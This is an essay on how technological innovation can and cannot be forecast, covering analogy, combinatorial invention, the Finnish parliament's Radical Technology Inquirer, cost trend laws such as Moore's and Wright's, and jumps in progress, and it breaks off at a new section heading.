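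Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist, held that analogy had helped produce every discovery not made by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he may have overstated this. Even if he was right, he counted only discoveries. We would also need to count the analogies that led to no discovery before we could know how far to trust analogy.

*Survivorship bias* is the error of counting only the cases that remain visible. Suppose engineers propose 100 extensions of successful technologies, and 20 work. Decades later, people use all 20 and remember ten of the 80 failures. Somebody who reviews the 30 remembered cases will conclude that such proposals succeed two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is one-fifth.

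After jet engines had largely replaced piston engines in fast aircraft, engineers tried gas turbines in other machines. Turbines now drive helicopters, many warships and a large share of the world's power stations, so the extension looks natural. Carmakers were just as hopeful. Rover showed a turbine car in 1950, and in the 1960s Chrysler lent 50 turbine cars to more than 200 American drivers for trials. The cars ran smoothly and could burn many kinds of fuel, but a turbine is efficient only near full power, and a car spends most of its time well below that. Few people today would think of the turbine car as something the jet engine led to.

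Knowing the outcome also changes what people see as similar. After the Covid-19 vaccines had worked, the earlier mRNA trials looked like obvious steps towards them. If the vaccines had failed, commentators could have pointed out that no mRNA product had ever reached the market and that the resemblance to older vaccines was superficial. A reliable estimate would therefore need generalisations that people wrote down before anyone knew the results, along with the similarities they based them on.

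Fusion is an exception because its failures are famous. Governments and investors still fund the research, and people remember the old promises with each new machine. A project that loses its funding after five years leaves little except reports, which the next group to draw the same analogy may never read.

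## What links between generic technologies show and leave open

Forecasters can compare two technologies, such as fusion and fission, to see how alike they are. They can also ask whether linking two generic technologies, such as lasers and machine learning, might produce something new. If innovations come from such links, a forecaster who knew all the existing technologies could in principle search for the next innovations.

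### New technologies as combinations of old ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out a detailed version of this view in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every technology combines components that are themselves technologies, and that each new technology can become a component of later ones. Johannes Gutenberg's printing system, from around 1450, combined paper, oil-based ink, metal type and a press like those winemakers used. Gutenberg could cast the type because he had worked as a goldsmith.

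Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the idea in 2006 with a program that designed electronic circuits. It started from one simple component, wired components together at random, and kept a circuit if it did a job on a set list better than any earlier circuit. The program could then use that circuit as a component. In several runs it produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. The number of different ways a circuit of that size could behave has more than 177,000 digits, so a blind search for an adder would have failed. The program succeeded by building on simpler circuits. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler jobs off the list, it no longer produced circuits for the complex ones.

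The experiment shows how combination can build complicated things in small steps. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of jobs themselves, whereas a forecaster also has to work out what people will want.

Patents give the view some support. Hyejin Youn and colleagues reported in 2015 that about three-quarters of American patents from 1790 to 2010 carried two or more of the patent office's technology codes. However, the office revises its codes and applies them to old patents, so they reflect how examiners later understood an invention, not what anyone could have foreseen.

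The economist Martin Weitzman worked out how the number of possible combinations grows with the number of technologies in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A set of *n* technologies contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 technologies give 4,950 pairs. They also give 161,700 groups of three, as the hundred candidate battery materials did, and about 3.9 million groups of four. A panel that spent one working hour on each combination would need about two and a half years for the pairs and about 80 years for the groups of three. Adding one more technology would create another 100 pairs and 4,950 groups of three.

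Weitzman was optimistic about economic growth because possible combinations multiply so fast that people will run short of money and time to develop ideas long before they run short of ideas. The same abundance makes forecasting harder. If five of the 4,950 pairs will lead to important products, someone who picks 50 pairs at random has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

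Experts can dismiss many pairs at a glance, but even a promising pair can lead to several different products. A laser and a glass fibre can make a telephone line, a surgical instrument or a sensor that detects strain in a bridge. Sometimes the parts are known but the effect that connects them is not. A list from 1890 could have included the electrical discharge tube and the photographic plate, but nobody had a reason to put them together until Röntgen discovered X-rays.

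### The adjacent possible

The American biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term *adjacent possible* for the set of new molecules that a single reaction among the existing molecules in a flask could produce. Once some of these form, further molecules come within reach. Kauffman applied the idea to technology, where the adjacent possible is whatever people could make in one step from what they already have.

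This helps explain why some good ideas fail for a long time. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer made of gears, but never completed it. Engineers built such machines a century later, using electrical relays and then electronic valves. The idea is much vaguer as a guide to the future, because nobody has defined how large one step is. Mathematicians have turned the idea into an urn model, which describes how often new things appear but doesn't identify them.

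Kauffman also argues that nobody can list in advance all the uses of a thing. People use a screwdriver to turn screws, but also to open tins of paint, scrape off putty or wedge a door. Each use depends on what else is at hand and what somebody wants to do, and Kauffman thinks no procedure could generate them all. He finds the same pattern in evolution. Many fish control their depth with a gas-filled swim bladder, which evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. A biologist who studied those lungs would have had no reason to list buoyancy among their future functions. Kauffman concludes that we cannot assign probabilities to the future of technology or of life, because we do not know the full set of possibilities.

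The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, since a forecaster can still give odds for the known uses and for "something else". Kauffman's point counts against any claim to have estimated the total effect of a new technology. How much this matters depends on whether the unlisted uses are minor, as they are for screwdrivers, which mostly turn screws.

### What people expected of the laser

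The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought unlisted uses are often the important ones, and the laser was one of his main examples. *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) repeats a story from Charles Townes, whose work with Arthur Schawlow at Bell Labs led to the laser. The company's patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent because light had never been important in communications and they saw little value in the invention for a telephone company.

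Laser light later transformed the telephone business. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at a time, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. Surgeons, printers and makers of compact discs also found uses for the laser.

Rosenberg's explanation is that a new technology often depends on others that do not exist yet. Fog and rain block a beam of light in the open air, so a telephone company needs something to guide it. Glass fibres in the early 1960s were far too cloudy, with only 1 per cent of the light remaining after about 20 metres. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated that impurities caused most of the loss, and that fibres would be practical if 1 per cent of the light remained after a kilometre. The glass company Corning made such a fibre in 1970. The lawyers had judged a link between two technologies,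 but the value of that link depended on a third, the glass fibre.

Others foresaw more uses for the laser than the lawyers did. When Theodore Maiman announced the first working laser in July 1960, he suggested that it could increase the number of communication channels and concentrate light for industry, chemistry and medicine. Gordon Gould, who had independently worked out a design for a laser in 1957, proposed using it for measurement, radar and nuclear fusion. People who understood the device could therefore easily imagine its broad functions, but they could not say which would become important.

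Specific products were harder to foresee, even when every part was known. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver patented the bar code in 1952, and their experimental reader used a 500-watt light bulb. From 1960 anyone could in principle have paired the bar code with the laser, but supermarkets began scanning groceries with lasers only in 1974. They first needed cheaper lasers, affordable computers and manufacturers to agree on a common code.

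### Inventions that several people make at once

Inventors have reached the same result independently many times, which would hardly ever happen if the possibilities were as numerous as the arithmetic suggests. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922, in an article that asked whether inventions are inevitable.

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently invented the modern process for making aluminium. Each dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Chemists had known since the 1850s that a current could separate aluminium from molten salts, and improved generators had recently made large currents affordable.

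The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. He reported in 1961 that 179 of them involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and a few involved as many as nine. Merton came to see multiple discovery as normal. He thought many discoveries have a single author only because rivals gave up when they heard that somebody else had finished.

These cases matter for foresight because frequent coincidences suggest that existing knowledge had already narrowed the options. If two teams each choose at random from a thousand approaches, they will choose the same one only once in a thousand times. If their training and materials leave just five sensible approaches, they will choose the same one one time in five.

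The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce a pattern very like Merton's, without anything guiding discoverers towards a particular discovery. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, two men will reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three men in 61 and four men in 15. For discoveries, Merton had found 179, 51 and 17.

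But Price's tree has only one apple for each man. With a million apples, the thousand men would produce less than one coincidence on average. His explanation still requires the number of discoveries within reach to be fairly small compared with the number of people looking, and a forecaster would like to know whether it is.

The historical lists probably exaggerate how small it is. They include only inventions that more than one person made, so they cannot show what share of all inventions these were. They also depend on what counts as the same invention, as the economist Jacob Schmookler objected. In the 1780s James Rumsey drove a steamboat with a jet of water, while John Fitch drove his with oars. In Kuusi and Meyer's terms, the two men reached the same target with different techniques. Counting both as inventors of the steamboat shows that the target could be reached, but gives little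 evidence of whether anyone could have predicted the technique.

Hall and Héroult found the same technique, so they are better evidence about what an innovation will be. Existing knowledge had evidently helped chemists in the field narrow their search, but they still had to search. As Popper's argument implies, a forecaster who named the right salt in 1885 would have been very close to inventing the process. An outsider could more safely have predicted that somebody would soon make aluminium cheaply with electricity.

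Existing links are most useful for setting an earliest date. Aluminium made by electric current could not become cheap before large generators did. Links are much less useful for setting a latest date, because an innovation can come long after it becomes possible. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported similar findings in 1900, although botanists could have done the same experiments at any time in between. In about a third of Merton's multiples, which are discoveries made independently more than once, the discoveries were ten or more years apart. Wheels and suitcases had coexisted for generations before Bernard Sadow patented a suitcase on wheels in 1972 and stores began to sell it widely.

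A stricter test is to predict something from existing links and then see whether it happens. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other reported that blood flows poorly in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients.

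Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tested a similar idea on a larger scale in 2019, with software that learned associations between words from about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. They gave it only papers from before a chosen year and used it to rank materials that might turn heat into electricity. The 50 highest-ranked materials were about eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied for this use within five years. This narrows the search considerably, but the researchers had fixed the goal beforehand, and they measured what other scientists went on to study, which is easier to predict than what will work.

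### The Radical Technology Inquirer

The Finnish parliament has tried to use links on a much broader scale. In 2012 its Committee for the Future asked the futurist Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi to develop a way of comparing technologies across the whole of society. They called it the Radical Technology Inquirer and published the first results in 2013. *Radical Technology Inquirer* (Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, 2022) describes the improved 2018 version.

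The team observed that the technology that changes an industry often comes from outside it. Automated driving, for example, came to the car industry from information technology. The team therefore listed 100 "anticipated radical technologies" and 20 functions that every society has to perform, such as passenger transport, health care, acquiring information and running its power structures. For each function, they described the usual way of performing it and a possible challenger. For passenger transport, these were the private car with a driver and a service that uses driverless vehicles.

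Each technology on the list is a group of solutions to the same problem. To be included, it needed a recent research breakthrough or clear signs that it was spreading in the market. Members of a Finnish-language social media group looked for such signs in the news, and the team selected 1,600 links that 213 people had suggested. Linturi and colleagues admit that some breakthroughs surprise even a large group, and they rely on news monitoring to catch these afterward. The method is therefore mostly about the consequences of discoveries already made.

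Linking 100 technologies to 20 functions requires 2,000 judgements, whereas scoring every pair of technologies would require 4,950. The team did not score combinations. They think nobody can foresee in detail how innovations will interact over 20 years. Combinations appear only in the descriptions of the challengers, most of which need several new technologies at once.

Each judgement produces a score for what a technology would do for a function once it had matured:

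| Points | Expected effect on the function |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a relevant effect |
| 1 | A concrete benefit that makes the technology worth using |
| 3 | Worth €2–20 per person per year, or 1–10 hours of a person's time |
| 5 | Worth €20–200 per person per year, or 10–100 hours |
| 10 | Makes the challenger possible, as one option among others |
| 20 | The challenger cannot do without it |

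For 10 or 20 points, the effect must also exceed €200 per person per year or influence the weekly life of at least one person in ten.

The team adds up a technology's 20 scores and multiplies the sum by the technology's maturity, rated from 1 to 7. At level 1, researchers have published a theoretical model that shows the principle is possible. At level 4, they have a working prototype that could go into production, and at level 7, companies are selling competing products to a growing number of customers.

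### How the scores work out

Neural networks and deep learning came first in 2018. They received 20 points for each of four functions: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. They also received 10 points for each of seven functions, 5 for each of another seven and 3 for each of the remaining two, for a sum of 191. Their maturity score was 5, meaning well-funded companies were competing to finish products. This gave a total of 191 × 5 = 955. Self-driving cars and trucks came second with 134 × 5 = 670.

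The team was right to expect neural networks to matter in many parts of society. But six years after AlexNet, the field was no longer a weak signal. The score also did not indicate which kinds of network would be useful, or for which products.

Two lower entries show how much the formula depends on maturity. Cloud computing and storage received 57 points, with no 20s and small scores for 13 functions. Curing and preventing dementia received 44 points, including 20 for health care and 10 for existential meaning. Cloud computing was at maturity level 7 and the dementia cure at level 3, so their totals were 57 × 7 = 399 and 44 × 3 = 132. Multiplying by maturity turned a 30 per cent lead in points into a total three times as high. At level 7, the dementia cure would have scored 308.

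Amazon had been selling cloud computing since 2006, so by 2018 there was little doubt that it worked. A dementia cure was more uncertain and arguably more important, and it was the kind of breakthrough that people want foresight to help with. The multiplication also counts level 6 as twice as good as level 3, although the levels only show the order of the stages. Linturi and colleagues call the resulting ranking only indicative.

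The points also favour technologies that serve several functions. A technology that scores 3 for two functions gets 6 points, more than one that scores 5 for a single function, even though the first could be worth at most €40 per person per year and the second up to €200. The scale does not distinguish between values above €200, so a cure worth €2,000 per person would get no more points for the size of its benefit than one worth €300.

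The team defends this by arguing that technologies with uses in many sectors attract more and steadier investment than those with uses in only one. They designed the scoring with the Internet of 1993 in mind. It was immature and not critical to any sector, but it would have earned a few points in nearly all of them. This describes the Internet well, but a formula fitted to one famous success may also give high scores to technologies that had modest uses everywhere in 1993 and came to nothing.

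Linturi and Kuusi made all 2,000 judgements themselves. Contributors and 88 experts in 12 workshops then reviewed the lists and scores, and Linturi and Kuusi decided the final scores. Linturi and colleagues count this as a limitation but see no easy alternative, because a score of 5 in logistics has to mean the same as a 5 in health care and no expert knows every sector. They could have measured the effect of relying on two people by asking another pair to score a sample independently.

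### Predicting progress without predicting winners

Linturi and colleagues also accept that "winning technologies cannot be anticipated" by this method. An entry such as driverless cars covers every design that might work, so forecasting that it will mature predicts that engineers will find a working design, but not which one. The team hopes that Kuusi and Meyer's model of technological generalisations could help them trace the steps in between in later versions.

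Legislators may not need to know which technology will win. They can write liability rules for driverless cars without knowing whether the cars will detect their surroundings with cameras or lasers. According to the preface to the full results, *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2018), the committee wanted 100 aims for legislation and a list of future professions as well as a ranking. The results are much less useful to an investor who has to choose between a maker of cameras and a maker of laser sensors.

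*Technological change 2013–2016* (Linturi, 2016) is the best available check on the method. It rates how far each technology on the 2013 list had advanced, and gives the fastest a 5.

| Rank in 2013 | Average progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

Higher-ranked technologies had advanced faster on average, and the order held for all four groups. In the foreword, Ville Vähämäki, the member of parliament who chaired the project, took this as evidence that the model can predict the speed and probability of technological progress.

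The evidence is weaker than the neat order suggests. Linturi rated progress on a list he had helped to rank. He drew mainly on about a thousand news items from the same social media group, so technologies that interested its members were more likely to look as if they were advancing. He did look for progress the group had missed, and found some.

The 2013 formula also included each technology's maturity and how much companies were spending on it. Technologies with large budgets usually make more progress over the next three years, so a simple ranking by spending might have predicted progress just as well. Linturi acknowledges both factors but thinks the breadth of possible uses is probably the main explanation. Six years later, he and his colleagues wrote that nobody had investigated this empirically.

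Progress in 2016 did not guarantee later success. Vacuum trains, which would run through tubes with most of the air removed, received a 4. Linturi mentioned a test track under construction in California for Hyperloop, a version nobody had proposed three years earlier. Hyperloop One, the best-funded company in the field, closed at the end of 2023 without carrying a paying passenger. Augmented-reality glasses received a 5 and seemed close to a very broad breakthrough, but Microsoft stopped making its HoloLens headset in 2024. The top marks for cheap solar power and DNA sequencing have held up much better.

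The follow-up also measured only technologies that were on the list. It proposed more than a dozen new categories, including blockchains, robots that can hold a conversation, and general AI. Some of these were not new in 2013; Bitcoin, which introduced the blockchain, had been running since 2009. The technologies on a list can therefore advance as expected even if the list leaves out others that later seem important.

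### From rejecting AI to relying on it

People had suggested that AI could do some of the scoring. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Linturi and colleagues rejected this because they thought AI would be weak at understanding social needs and even weaker at imagining new ways to meet them. Neural networks topped their list at the time, with 20 points for acquiring information. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

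By 2024 the Finnish project was trying generative AI. One aim was to make the method less labour-intensive, according to *AI-assisted technology foresight*, a page from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. The pilot covered a single technology. *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) documents the AI's analysis in 272 pages so that others can judge its reliability. EPTA's *Radical Technology Inquirer* reports that AI systems improved enough during the pilot to search systematically for new technologies as well.

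Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used generative AI in most steps of the next full edition, *Societal transformations 2026*. It again covers 100 technologies and 20 functions, now up to 2045. It has a summary of about 90 pages and more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which are intended mainly for other AI systems to read. Users are supposed to question a chatbot that has the material.

Linturi helped to write both the 2022 rejection and the 2026 edition. His change of course shows that the tools improved quickly, and that giving a technology a high score did not help the forecasters foresee what it would soon do for their own work. The original objection may still be right, because AI can save a great deal of labour without being good at imagining new social needs. One stated goal of Björkroth and colleagues is to find out how far AI can support the whole process.

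Checking the results will be difficult. Having a current AI system score the technologies of 2013 and comparing its ranking with what happened would not be a fair test, because its training data includes those outcomes. A fair test needs a system whose training data ends before the outcomes, or a wait of several years for new ones.

The World Economic Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026) similarly replaced a survey of experts with nominations by language models, and used three separate models to cross-check the output. If the models learned from much the same articles, their agreement may only reflect what was fashionable in those articles.

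AI relaxes one limit on reasoning from links, the time needed to examine every combination. A program that spent a minute on each of the 161,700 groups of three technologies would finish in less than four months, and many copies running in parallel could finish in a day. The program would still need grounds for preferring some groups to others. In 1960, the grounds for linking the laser to the telephone depended on a glass fibre that nobody had yet made.

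## What trend lines predict without knowing the next invention

Telecommunications improved fairly regularly, even though forecasters in 1960 did not expect glass fibre. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, tracks the data a link can carry each second multiplied by the distance it can carry them, from 1840 to 2015. This measure never jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress, even when fibre replaced copper. A forecaster who extended the curve could have been roughly right about performance without having heard of glass fibre.

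Popper argued that nobody can know a discovery before somebody makes it. Even if that is true of every discovery, a technology may still improve at a steady rate. In 1956 a solar panel that could generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. In 2013 it cost 82 cents. No physicist in 1956 could have listed the improvements that made this possible, but from 1980 the price fell by about 10 per cent a year on average.

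### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the American chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, which would take the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

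*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*at*)

Here *C*₀ is the cost today, *t* is the number of years from now, and *a* is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. If *a* is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled:

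*C* = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*w*)

*C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the total number made so far, and *w* measures how fast makers learn. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent. If the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design. Later researchers applied his formula to whole classes of product, such as solar panels of every kind, in which new designs keep replacing old ones. Only this broader use is relevant to whether people can forecast innovation.

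### Tests on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas of this type on 62 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, solar panels and beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was only slightly worse. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the team dropped it.

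Computer hardware improved unusually fast, but its costs followed the same kind of curve as those of technologies that improved much more slowly. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula mattered little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law only slightly outperforms Moore's, and that when one is badly wrong, the other usually errs in the same direction.

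The engineer Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. If total production grows exponentially at a rate *g* while costs fall exponentially at a rate *a*, Wright's law holds automatically, with *w* = *a*/*g*. For example, if *a* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.30, production doubles every 2.3 years and each doubling cuts the cost by about 21 per cent. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

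If a government buys more of a technology to make it cheaper, this will work under Wright's law, but under Moore's law the cost falls at the same rate whatever the government buys. The two laws also give different forecasts once production growth slows. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) forecasts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if Moore's law holds, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. Production growth must slow before 2050, because at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

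### How far a forecast may miss

A trend line alone doesn't show how far off its forecasts may be. To estimate this error, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by a fixed amount, the drift, and also moves up or down by a random shock. Each shock has a lasting effect on the price. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

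For a forecast *t* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the error in log cost is roughly

*σ*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

where *σ* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the brackets covers the shocks still to come. The second arises because the forecaster has estimated the drift from only *m* changes, and a mistake in the slope of a line grows with distance.

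Suppose that log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year, that *σ* is 0.15, and that a forecaster with ten yearly changes looks ten years ahead:

- The expected fall in log cost is 10 × 0.10 = 1, so the central estimate is e^(−1), or 37 per cent of today's cost.
- The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/10) = 0.45, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.67.
- One standard deviation either side gives a range from e^(−1.67) to e^(−0.33), or about 19 to 72 per cent of today's cost.

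About two outcomes in three should fall within that range. There is also a roughly 7 per cent chance that the technology will be no cheaper in ten years than it is today. More data help only a little, because the future shocks remain. With 33 yearly changes instead of ten, the range narrows to about 21 to 63 per cent.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 hindcasts. Each used six years of cost data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for these runs widens the range in the example to about 15 to 90 per cent. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, which made them less predictable.

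The example uses the drift and shock size that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels, so anyone can now check their forecast. Their central estimate was that the price would fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 30 cents in 2023. The actual 2023 price was 31 cents, or about 24 cents in 2013 money, which is well within the expected range. During those ten years, manufacturers began to slice silicon with diamond-coated wire, which wastes less of it, and replaced the standard cell with a design called PERC that reflects unused light back into the silicon. The forecast did not require knowledge of either change. However, researchers had invented PERC in the 1980s, so some of the progress came from putting old inventions to use.

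### Novelties as coloured balls

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) models how often new things appear, using Kauffman's idea that each new thing makes others possible. The model is an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for an idea, a song or an invention. Somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, so that familiar things become more likely to recur. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds *ν* + 1 balls in colours new to the urn.

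When *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, new colours keep appearing, but more and more slowly. The number of different colours drawn then grows in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power *ν*/*ρ*. If *ν* is 2 and *ρ* is 4, the power is one half, so a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours.

Tria and colleagues found the same kind of slowing growth in words in texts, songs people played online, pages Wikipedia contributors edited, and tags people attached to photographs and web pages. Novelties on related subjects also came in clusters, as they would if one led to another. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this with Hoppe's earlier urn model, in which one novelty doesn't help bring about the next and the number of colours grows only logarithmically. A very large but fixed stock of possibilities doesn't match the data either, according to *Zipf's,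 Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018).

In the model, the number of novelties does not depend on what they are. Swapping the names of any two colours that had not yet appeared would not change any prediction. A forecaster could therefore know the growth law exactly and still have no idea what will come next, so Popper's conclusion about single discoveries can hold even if discoveries arrive at a regular rate.

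Even the number of novelties is less certain than the growth law suggests. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) notes that when *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, the spread between runs grows in proportion to the average. Two urns with the same rules can end up with quite different totals, and the percentage gap does not shrink with more draws.

Most of these novelties were also very minor. A song counts as a novelty the first time a listener plays it, even if millions already know it. Tria and colleagues only speculate that the model might apply to technological innovation, and they leave out how people combine or modify existing things.

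### Technologies without a usable curve

The evidence from past cost curves comes from technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record. Nagy and colleagues chose technologies by data availability and required at least ten consecutive years of data, which excluded any product that failed after three. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They judged this from each full record, including years that a forecaster at the time would not have seen. Their error estimates therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and someone choosing among new technologies cannot be sure which ones will.

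People also tend to notice a regular curve after it has formed. Moore, in *Understanding Moore's Law*, observed that people had come to use "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Anyone who searches through hundreds of measures will find some straight lines by chance, and those are the least likely to continue.

Some new technologies, such as fusion electricity, have no past prices from which to extend a trend line. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen by splitting water, says that researchers either cannot determine the learning rates of young technologies or can estimate them only very uncertainly. A cost forecast also depends on what researchers count as one technology. Suppose costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of the capacity built, and companies that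 have built one gigawatt of each of two kinds of machine then add two gigawatts of the first kind. If the two kinds share what their makers learn, total capacity has doubled and both become 20 per cent cheaper. If they share nothing, capacity of the first kind has tripled and its cost falls by 30 per cent, while the other gets no cheaper.

### Ceilings and breaks in the trend

Some trend lines have to flatten. A typical coal power station turns about a third of the heat in its fuel into electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that even reaching two-thirds, a spectacular improvement, would only halve the fuel needed, while the price of solar panels has halved about every seven and a half years.

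Some limits on how far costs can fall show up only when forecasters divide a cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind and solar power in more than 60 countries. The price of solar panels and the cost of installing them have both fallen by about 12 per cent a year. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. A plausible reason is that manufacturers cut costs by making turbines larger, and larger turbines are harder to put up. The total cost of wind power should therefore level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, although a single curve fitted to the total would keep falling.

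One measure of a technology can reach a limit while another keeps improving. The clock speed of computer processors rose steeply until about 2004, then almost stopped rising at a few gigahertz because faster chips produced more heat than designers could remove. The number of transistors on a chip continued to grow. Both trends were well established in 2004, but extending the transistor trend would have given a much better forecast than extending the clock speed trend.

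Trends can also change for reasons unrelated to physical limits. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, collected the costs of 4,405 rocket launches. The average cost of lifting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, then barely changed for two decades. Extending the early trend in 1972 would have given about $2,200 by 1990, roughly a ninth of the actual cost. The fall later resumed, and a statistical test dates its acceleration to 2010, when SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. By 2025 the cost was $3,868.

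Terzi and Nicoli find that launch costs follow Wright's law closely, falling about 21 per cent with each doubling of the total payload launched. But the rate was 17 per cent during the Cold War and 44 per cent afterwards. When they fitted the law to data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years, they generally underestimated how far costs would fall.

Smooth trend lines can also hide uneven progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. For 29 capabilities, such as memory speed, they looked for bursts of progress, meaning years when the best products improved by more than about 26 per cent. Of these bursts, 78 per cent lasted a single year. They then tried to predict bursts for 204 capabilities, and the predictions became slightly worse when they added twenty facts about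 products and manufacturers to each capability's history. A forecaster may therefore know a technology's average rate of improvement over twenty years but not whether next year will bring a large advance.

### How often progress jumps

To find out how common large jumps are, AI Impacts researchers collected 21 suspected cases and examined 38 related trends. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. If a record had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

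| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
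| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 of the 38 (32 per cent) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. AI Impacts treats these shares as rough upper bounds because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and guesses that about four (8 per cent of the 50) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

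Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of the progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps. But these rare jumps included some of the events that governments would most have wanted to foresee. A military planner in 1935 who extended the trend in explosives would have had no warning of the atomic bomb.

Many important inventions produced no jump in the trend line. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but the fall in American deaths from the disease never ran more than ten years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts also found no jump of that size in the power of particle accelerators or the strength of chess programs. AlexNet's image recognition result did not count as one either, though there were only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

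The size of a jump depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. If they assume linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped ahead by more than ten years of expected growth 11 times between 1637 and 1876. If they assume hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth, there were no jumps of that size. Someone who has seen the later data can often find a curve that makes a surprise look regular, but a forecaster has to choose the curve beforehand.

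### What a performance level makes possible

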